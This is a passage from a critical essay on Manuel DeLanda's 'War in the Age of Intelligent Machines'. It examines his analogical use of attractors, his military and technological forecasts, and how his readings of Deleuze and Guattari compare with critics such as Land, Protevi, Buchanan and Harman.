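In his introduction, DeLanda describes his use of self-organization as "more analogical than mathematical". Asked about the phrase in 2003, he told CTHEORY that nobody has a right to propose an attractor without some mathematical evidence that there is one. The evidence can be a complete model or just a time series, such as prices or election results measured over time. The investigator then has to disturb the system, for example by adding energy or spending money, and check whether it returns to its earlier state. DeLanda said he had not modelled warfare, either directly or through time series, and that such modelling was the only way to use the ideas non-metaphorically.

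By his own standard, then, the attractors in the military chapters are metaphors. DeLanda had reasons to hope they could become more than that. Attractors appear in mathematical models of very different mechanisms, which he takes as a sign that the mechanisms share a real structure. In an interview with the musician and writer Paul D. Miller, quoted in *Manuel De Landa*, he says that he borrows scientists' models of a process where they exist, and otherwise builds his own with philosophical resources such as Deleuze and Guattari. The problem is that the war book describes melting metal and a collapsing army in the same vocabulary, though only the description of melting metal is supported by measurements.

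His claim that a headquarters can choke on its own requests for information shows what better evidence would look like. Suppose that 60 new reports arrive from the front every hour and the staff can read 100. Some of the reports they read are unclear, so they ask for another one. Call the share of such reports r. While the staff is fully busy, the backlog changes each hour by:

60 + 100r − 100 = 100r − 40

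If r is 0.3, the backlog shrinks by 10 reports an hour. If a surprise attack added 200 reports, the headquarters would return to normal in 20 hours. Its normal state is an attractor because it returns there after a disturbance. If r is 0.5, the backlog grows by 10 reports an hour and the staff never catches up. The threshold is 0.4, and near it, a slightly less trusting staff can cause the headquarters to collapse instead of recovering.

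These numbers are invented. To test the idea on a real war, a historian would need message logs showing when each report arrived, when someone read it and what further requests it caused. Enemy attacks would serve as the pushes. If the model is right, backlogs should clear after an attack when r is below the threshold and keep growing when r is above it. The historian would also have to rule out simpler explanations for a recovery, such as a lull in the fighting or the arrival of more clerks.

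This example uses only the arithmetic of queues, not chaos theory, and it supports DeLanda's account of Vietnam better than a comparison with whirlpools does. His comparison of drilled soldiers with pendulum clocks is weaker, because clocks on a shared wall synchronize through small vibrations without anyone directing them, while soldiers follow a drum and a sergeant who can punish them. Moving in time may well create a bond between people, as the historian William McNeill argued in *Keeping Together in Time* (1995), but Maurice of Nassau's officers designed and enforced the exercises.

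The analogy still helps explain why a small extra load can wreck an organization that coped with earlier ones. It also encourages historians to look for patterns that no commander intended. But it cannot show that a particular army had an attractor, or when that army crossed a threshold. Bousquet's claim is more modest and easier to support. He asks how soldiers themselves used scientific ideas and metaphors, which he can document from their writings, whereas DeLanda uses chaos theory to explain the whole history of warfare.

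### The forecasts

Land thought the book "strangely enthralled by Cold War obsessions" for a work published in 1991, the year the Soviet Union dissolved. This is a fair criticism of the forecasts, since DeLanda worries about automated command in a nuclear confrontation between two superpowers. It applies less to his history of RAND, where the Cold War is the subject.

Land also objected to DeLanda's faith in Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the country's trade ministry started in 1982 to build computers that reason by logical inference. He found it peculiar that such a strong critic of centralized command would believe in a scheme run by bureaucrats, and he expected it to waste a huge amount of money. But his review appeared in 1995, three years after the main programme had ended. The programme had spent about $400 million and produced working machines that had almost no commercial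 success.

DeLanda was right that American fear of the project helped the Pentagon's research agency win money for its own programme, Strategic Computing. But he put inference engines, programs that draw conclusions from stored facts and rules, at the centre of robotics. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes how the American programme also fell short of the machine intelligence it promised. Engineers later made much more progress on perception, the problem Warner had identified, with programs that learn from examples.

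DeLanda expected armed forces to resist decentralized networks for a long time. But in the 1990s, American officers enthusiastically took up chaos and complexity theory and developed a doctrine called network-centric warfare, which was meant to make forces more adaptable by sharing information widely. The fast invasion of Iraq in 2003 seemed to prove the doctrine right, but references to it soon disappeared as the war went wrong, according to *How scientific ideas are reflected in practices of war* (2022), a Swedish Defence University article based on an interview with Bousquet. Bousquet concluded that the doctrine had kept the old centralizing impulses and the old obsession with gathering information. Some enthusiasts for the new technology had predicted that it would remove most of Clausewitz's friction, a hope DeLanda had warned against.

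Bousquet says Western militaries have pursued decentralization for 20 to 30 years without achieving it. If so, DeLanda underestimated how readily officers would adopt the language of networks, but he was largely right about their practice. His forecast is a little too hard to disprove, though, since every army keeps some hierarchy and he never said how much decentralization would prove him wrong. Bousquet explains the failure by arguing that state organizations are hierarchical by nature and that a fully decentralized army might no longer obey the state. This counts against DeLanda's advice, because a government could have good grounds for keeping control even when it makes the army less effective.

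DeLanda's original forecast about surveillance was better than his later assessment. The book describes a "Panspectron", in which sensors collect signals from everyone and computers pick out the interesting ones. Tyler lists a short 2001 essay in which DeLanda discusses the growing use of such military techniques on civilians in peacetime. When CTHEORY asked him in 2003 about developments since the Gulf War, he saw nothing dramatic, only more computing power. But documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 helped to show that the US National Security Agency had secretly begun collecting records of Americans' phone calls and internet use in bulk in October 2001.

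In the 2003 interview, the philosopher John Protevi asked about a drone that had killed six suspected al-Qaida members in Yemen. DeLanda answered that it had not crossed the threshold to become a predatory machine, because people were guiding it remotely. He added that computing had moved into weapons through cheap satellite-guidance equipment that armies could attach to ordinary bombs, rather than through expensive smart bombs.

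Whether anyone has crossed the threshold since then depends partly on the definition. The US Defense Department counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Israel's Harpy drone, which circles until it detects a radar and then dives into it, fitted much of that description in the 1990s. It does the job DeLanda described for BRAVE 3000. But his predatory machine hunts people, which is much harder to do and verify. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode.

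Bareis and Bächle observe in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that it is often unclear which technologies people mean by "autonomous weapons" and what those technologies can do. Some drones in Ukraine are hard to classify because an operator picks the target, but software steers the last part of the flight if jamming cuts the connection. This is the kind of limited success that Warner expected. If engineers keep handing over one task at a time to software, there may be no clear point at which DeLanda's predatory machine arrives.

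## Does DeLanda read Deleuze correctly?

DeLanda took the terms "machinic phylum" and "war machine" from *A Thousand Plateaus* (1980), which Deleuze wrote with Guattari. He changed the meaning of both terms, and in later books he built his reading of Deleuze into a general theory of what exists. That theory could be sound even if he misreads Deleuze, because its soundness depends on what the world is like rather than on what Deleuze wrote.

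### The machinic phylum

Biologists use "phylum" for a large group of related organisms. Deleuze and Guattari apply the word to lineages of technology, and one of their examples is the difference between a cast-steel sabre and a forged iron sword. The smith makes the sabre by melting iron at a high temperature and removing carbon in stages, and makes the sword by hammering and quenching the metal. The two methods exploit different thresholds in the metal and produce a sabre that slashes and a sword that pierces. In passages that appear in the online entry *machinic phylum*, Deleuze and Guattari define a phylum as a "constellation of singularities" that certain operations can prolong and that converges on "traits of expression" such as hardness and sharpness.

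Deleuze and Guattari see one flow of matter "in movement, in flux, in variation" behind the separate lineages. People can only follow this flow, and the artisan is the person who does so. Their model artisan is the metalworker.

DeLanda still writes about artisans, but he defines the phylum as "the overall set of self-organizing processes in the universe", without mentioning them or their operations. A stream or an oscillating chemical reaction belongs to his phylum even if no artisan works on it. Deleuze and Guattari partly allow for this, since they call the phylum "natural or artificial, and both simultaneously". But they also connect it with desire, which DeLanda leaves out of his definition.

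The change gives the concept content that physicists can investigate and lets DeLanda compare a general with a smith, but it also makes the concept much less selective. If whirlpools, drill and markets all belong to the phylum, membership explains little about any of them. "Self-organizing" also describes metalwork poorly, because a smith has to forge the steel. An outline of the 1991 book by Protevi, the philosopher who later questioned DeLanda for CTHEORY, shows that DeLanda sometimes uses the term more narrowly, for the point at which a particular set of parts begins to work as a system. That use is closer to *A Thousand Plateaus*, where nomads combine a rider, a horse and a bow.

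### The war machine

In a seminar of 6 November 1979, which Purdue University (2020) published in English, Deleuze contrasted the war machine with the state, or "apparatus of capture". He said that nomads had invented the war machine, but insisted he did not mean that they had invented armies. In *A Thousand Plateaus*, a state has no war machine of its own and has to appropriate one, which then becomes its army. Nomads originally organize themselves to move across open space, not to wage war, and they fight when states and cities get in the way. Rhuthmos' *Gilles Deleuze & Felix Guattari and the Rhuthmoi of War* points out that this is hard to reconcile with Deleuze and Guattari's suggestion that many early states fell because they had no war machine to defend them.

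DeLanda knows the distinction, but in most of the book he uses "war machine" to mean simply an army and its parts. Early in his first chapter he contrasts the fast nomad armies, which used loose cavalry formations and flexible tactics, with the dense infantry of settled states, which could not change its plan once ordered to engage. He thinks the nomads were superior until mobile artillery appeared in the late fifteenth century. State armies later absorbed some nomad methods, for example when colonial troops "went native".

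This lets DeLanda explain differences that the original opposition does not. Frederick's army and Napoleon's both belonged to states, so calling them both captured war machines does little to explain why they fought so differently. But he loses the politics of the original concept. For Deleuze and Guattari, an artistic movement can be a war machine, and what matters is that it escapes the state. DeLanda mostly cares whether an organization is decentralized, and a decentralized army can serve a state very well. The German tank commanders of 1940 had a lot of freedom and used it to serve a dictatorship. DeLanda's advice to the Pentagon would also strengthen a state, and Deleuze and Guattari would probably have called that capture.

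Deleuze warned in the seminar that his opposition was abstract and that in practice everything is mixed. DeLanda's history of the mixture is therefore a legitimate use of the idea, but a reader who knew only his book would misunderstand what "war machine" originally meant.

### A soap bubble and a salt crystal

DeLanda made his realist reading explicit in *Intensive Science and Virtual Philosophy* (2002). The simplest example of it, which he also gave to CTHEORY, is the comparison of a soap bubble with a salt crystal. Stretching a soap film takes energy:

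energy of the film = surface tension × surface area

A soap film pulls itself into a sphere because a sphere encloses a given volume of air with the least area, and so the least surface energy. The atoms in a salt crystal settle into the arrangement that minimizes the energy of their bonds, which produces a cube. Different forces shape the two objects, but both processes end at an energy minimum. DeLanda told CTHEORY that both are "actualizations of the same topological point". Topology studies the features that survive stretching and bending, and a graph with one lowest point still has one after stretching.

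DeLanda identifies such shared structures with what Deleuze calls the virtual, meaning what is real but not actual. A small equation shows the idea:

rate of change of x = x − x³

The rate is zero when x is −1, 0 or 1, so x can rest at any of these values. From any other positive value, x moves towards 1, and from any other negative value it moves towards −1. If x is resting at 1, small disturbances die out, but a push that takes x below 0 sends it to −1. The attractor at −1 was therefore a real feature of the system even while x was at 1. In DeLanda's reading, the whole pattern of attractors and thresholds is virtual, and the path that x takes is actual.

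Protevi (2002), in *Review of Manuel DeLanda, Intensive Science & Virtual Philosophy*, divides the theory into three levels: actual products, such as a crystal of a certain size; the "intensive" processes that produce them, which change in kind when a quantity like temperature crosses a threshold; and the virtual structures of those processes. DeLanda wants these structures to replace essences, the fixed natures that earlier philosophers invoked to explain why things of one kind resemble each other. Two salt crystals are alike because similar processes made them, so nobody needs to suppose an eternal form of the salt crystal. The same virtual structure can also produce things as different as a bubble and a crystal.

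Much of this was already in the 1991 book. According to *machinic phylum*, DeLanda distinguishes on page 236 between actual physical systems, which follow paths through a space of possible states, and virtual ones, which attractors represent. Attractors determine a system's long-term tendencies, and bifurcations make novelty possible by changing those tendencies. DeLanda finds both ideas in Deleuze's *The Logic of Sense* (1969), though he admits that Deleuze did not mention bifurcations by name. He also says in the introduction that the machinic phylum is not a Platonic realm, because the growing complexity of actual things produces it. Land praised the book's "robust and sophisticated realism".

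DeLanda made the detailed argument later, with its mathematics, its attack on essences and its engagement with English-speaking philosophers of science. He also became bolder about society. In the war book he called his extension of self-organization to human affairs an analogy, but in a 1997 essay, according to Tyler's summary, he explained how one abstract structure can apply "literally" to geology, biology and society.

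### Science without Proust or Guattari

Casper Bruun Jensen, then a doctoral student in Denmark, told DeLanda in the CTHEORY interview that his reading of Deleuze was "highly selective". Deleuze wrote at length about Kafka, Proust and cinema, and literature departments took more interest in him than philosophy departments did. Jensen argued that a reader who emphasized those works would interpret Deleuze very differently. His criticism applies to DeLanda's approach in general, not specifically to the war book.

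DeLanda agreed that he was selective, but said that the rest of Deleuze's work makes sense only once readers know how Deleuze thinks the world works. For example, Deleuze follows the philosopher Henri Bergson in saying that a person who remembers something jumps into a virtual past, which DeLanda said requires that past to exist. Deleuze also says that great art involves "becoming-animal". DeLanda's point was that artists don't literally turn into animals, so readers need to know what does change.

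This is a good reason for studying the ontology, Deleuze's account of what exists, but it does not show that the ontology comes from science alone. In *Difference and Repetition* (1968) Deleuze discusses calculus and embryology at length, which fits DeLanda's reading. But he also borrows a phrase from Proust, "real without being actual, ideal without being abstract", to define the virtual, the concept that DeLanda considers most scientific.

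DeLanda admits on page 6 of *Intensive Science and Virtual Philosophy* that his reconstruction does "violence" to Deleuze's texts. Protevi says it omits Deleuze's style of continually changing his terms, the effect of his work with Guattari, and everything in his philosophy besides ontology. Protevi still considers the book one of the best on Deleuze he has read, and thinks that scholars who merely "badger" DeLanda over textual details would betray Deleuze's pragmatism. This defence is fair as long as readers know that the book is a reconstruction.

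### The dispute over Marxism

Protevi pressed DeLanda harder on politics in the CTHEORY interview, telling him that Deleuze and Guattari had avoided the usual faults of Marxist history. They denied that societies pass through fixed stages and treated capitalism as an adaptive network of businesses and states. They kept Marx's emphasis on production, where owners can force people to accept exploitative work by threatening their livelihood. On this view, it matters less whether small traders or giant firms later sell the goods.

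DeLanda replied that he would probably choose their version of economic history over any other Marxist one, but that they had misread the French historian Fernand Braudel. Braudel separates markets, where small producers have to accept the going price, from capitalism, where large firms can set it. DeLanda complained that *A Thousand Plateaus* quotes Braudel on one page and defines capitalism as a market economy on the next. Protevi conceded the point. DeLanda also said that the threat Protevi described works only where firms need expensive machinery and workers have few skills. He argued that employees in networks of small workshops can bargain or start their own businesses. This seems too optimistic, since small workshops have often exploited people with nowhere else to go, but he does identify conditions that make coercion easier.

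He then called Marxism Deleuze and Guattari's "little Oedipus", a familiar place to return to "after a wild day of deterritorializing". The joke was at their expense, because their *Anti-Oedipus* attacks psychoanalysts for forcing all desire back into the family. The joke offers a motive for their Marxism but doesn't refute it, and Deleuze did not treat Marxism as a dispensable comfort. He told the Italian philosopher Antonio Negri in 1990 that he and Guattari had both remained Marxists. DeLanda was unsure that Deleuze would accept his position. Deleuze writes of a virtual structure of society, but DeLanda rejects totalities such as "society as a whole" and recognizes only individual organizations, cities and other entities of various sizes. He calls this the most important difference between the original theory and the newer one in the abstract of one of his lectures, Synthetic Zero's *A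 Comparison of Deleuze's Assemblage Theory and the New Materialist Approach* (2017).

Protevi's outline shows what the war book loses by leaving Marxism out. In outlining DeLanda's pages on the origins of the military-industrial complex, Protevi adds in brackets that Deleuze and Guattari would call arms races "anti-production". Weapons absorb wealth that could have met people's needs, manufacturers profit from them, and workers still have to sell their labour. DeLanda explains in detail how arsenals disciplined craftsmen, but the concept of anti-production would help explain why military spending can suit an economy even in peacetime.

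### Land's "para-positivism"

Of these critics, only Land was reviewing the 1991 book. He complained that it sets science apart from economic life, which he called "para-positivism", and warned that this separation invites writers to treat social change as a moral drama. He pointed out that Benoit Mandelbrot, the mathematician known for fractals, first applied his rescaling methods to market prices. Chaos theory also received military money, since the US Air Force sponsored Edward Lorenz's famous 1963 paper on unpredictable flow. A history of war and computing could therefore treat chaos theory as part of its subject as well as its method.

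Calling DeLanda a positivist is a little misleading, because positivists limit knowledge to what people can observe, while DeLanda believes in unobserved causes, a view he defended against Ihde. In the CTHEORY interview he also denied that there is such a thing as "science" in general. Neither point answers Land's complaint, which is about where scientific ideas come from. DeLanda's history of ballistics does connect mathematics with the needs of gunners, so the complaint applies mainly to the physics he uses to explain everything else.

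### Buchanan on assemblages

The harshest criticism of DeLanda's reading comes from the Deleuze scholar Ian Buchanan (2014), in *Assemblage Theory and Schizoanalysis*. Buchanan criticizes *A New Philosophy of Society* (2006) and does not discuss the war book. In the 2006 book, DeLanda treats an assemblage as a whole whose properties emerge from the interaction of its parts. His example is how European hospitals, schools and prisons became bureaucratic over two centuries as people replaced one daily routine after another. Buchanan objects that an assemblage is not a whole made of parts, that individual acts do not add up to an assemblage, and that assemblages do not change bit by bit. In *Anti-Oedipus*, the state appears "fully armed", all at once, because it is first of all an idea.

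For Buchanan, an assemblage is a purposeful arrangement with one side made up of bodies and actions and the other of words and ideas. Words can change a person's status without touching the body, and DeLanda's physics of armies leaves this out. For example, the French government's 1793 decree of mass conscription made men liable for service before any of them had marched or drilled. DeLanda's concept of a "reservoir" of citizens describes the manpower, but not how the decree could turn a citizen into a soldier.

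Buchanan also says that DeLanda reverses the actual and the virtual. He argues that in *Anti-Oedipus* the structure of authority is actual and the "bits and pieces" are virtual, though he admits that this sounds counterintuitive. His evidence comes from a discussion of the unconscious, whereas DeLanda relies mostly on *Difference and Repetition* and *The Logic of Sense*, where the virtual has a structure of relations and singularities. DeLanda reads those two books better than Buchanan does on this point.

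Buchanan's criticisms apply less to the war book than to the later one. The war book nests parts inside wholes, but it also describes sudden changes at thresholds. Its subject is who gives orders to whom, and Buchanan stresses in *Assemblage theory and its discontents* (2015) that assemblage theory was originally concerned with power. In *Assemblage Theory, or, the Future of an Illusion* (2017), he adds that a theory which no longer draws on Deleuze and Guattari "cannot lay claim to being authentic". This is a reasonable objection to using their names, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

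### Weapons in Assemblage Theory

DeLanda returned to military history in *Assemblage Theory* (2016), whose third chapter is "Assemblages and the Weapons of War". The publisher's description on Books from Scotland's *Assemblage Theory* page presents the book as the first detailed overview of a theory that Deleuze never developed systematically. DeLanda also concedes that "assemblage" is an imperfect translation of the French *agencement*. Understanding Society's *A new exposition of assemblage theory* (2016) explains that the French word means both the activity of fitting things together and the result.

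The later book keeps the nested levels of War in the Age of Intelligent Machines (1991) but describes them as assemblages. A soldier with a weapon is an assemblage, and so are the unit and the army that contain them. The parts keep their independence, so an army that captures a gun can use it against its former owners. The whole also has causal powers of its own. For example, a formation can hold off cavalry that would ride down the same men if they were scattered.

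The bigger change is that DeLanda replaces Deleuze and Guattari's oppositions with variable settings. Territorialization measures how uniform an assemblage is and how sharp its boundaries are, and coding measures how far rules fix what its parts do. A drilled infantry block has high settings, and a loose force of nomad cavalry has lower ones. This suits mixed cases such as storm troopers, but it turns the conflict between nomads and the state into a difference of degree. In *Manuel DeLanda, Assemblage Theory*, a review of that later book rather than of *War in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, Ball (2018) accepts DeLanda's description of the later book as an extension of Deleuze and Guattari's work, while noting that he gives assemblages properties and capacities they had not envisioned.

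### Is the position sound anyway?

The bubble and the crystal are weak evidence for a virtual structure. Almost any smooth energy curve looks like a parabola near its lowest point, so very different systems will behave alike there for purely mathematical reasons. A sceptic can say that the two objects share only a mathematical description.

DeLanda has better examples available. As some systems approach chaos, their cycles repeatedly double in length, and the gaps between successive doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.669. The physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found this number in simple equations in the 1970s, and experimenters later measured values close to it in heated fluids and electronic circuits. Nobody chose the number, and the details of a particular fluid or circuit do not explain it. This is good evidence that DeLanda's "mechanism-independent" structures are objective.

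This leaves open whether the structures exist apart from the systems that have them. Graham Harman, a philosopher who shares DeLanda's realism, argues in *DeLanda's Ontology* (2008) that DeLanda goes wrong when he moves from individual things to attractors outside them. Arjen Kleinherenbrink (2020), who likewise examines DeLanda's assemblage theory rather than the war book, asks whether the entities it describes can account for similarity and change. DeLanda faces a dilemma. If the structures exist only in particular things, saying that two crystals share one may just restate that the crystals are alike. If the structures exist separately, they start to resemble the essences he wanted to abolish. In 1991 he leaned towards the first option when he wrote that actual things produce the phylum. By 2002, in Protevi's summary, the structures had "a certain autonomy" from the processes they govern.

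Military historians do not need to resolve this philosophical dilemma, because they would find the same threshold in the message logs of an overloaded headquarters whether attractors exist in a virtual realm or only in the habits of the staff.
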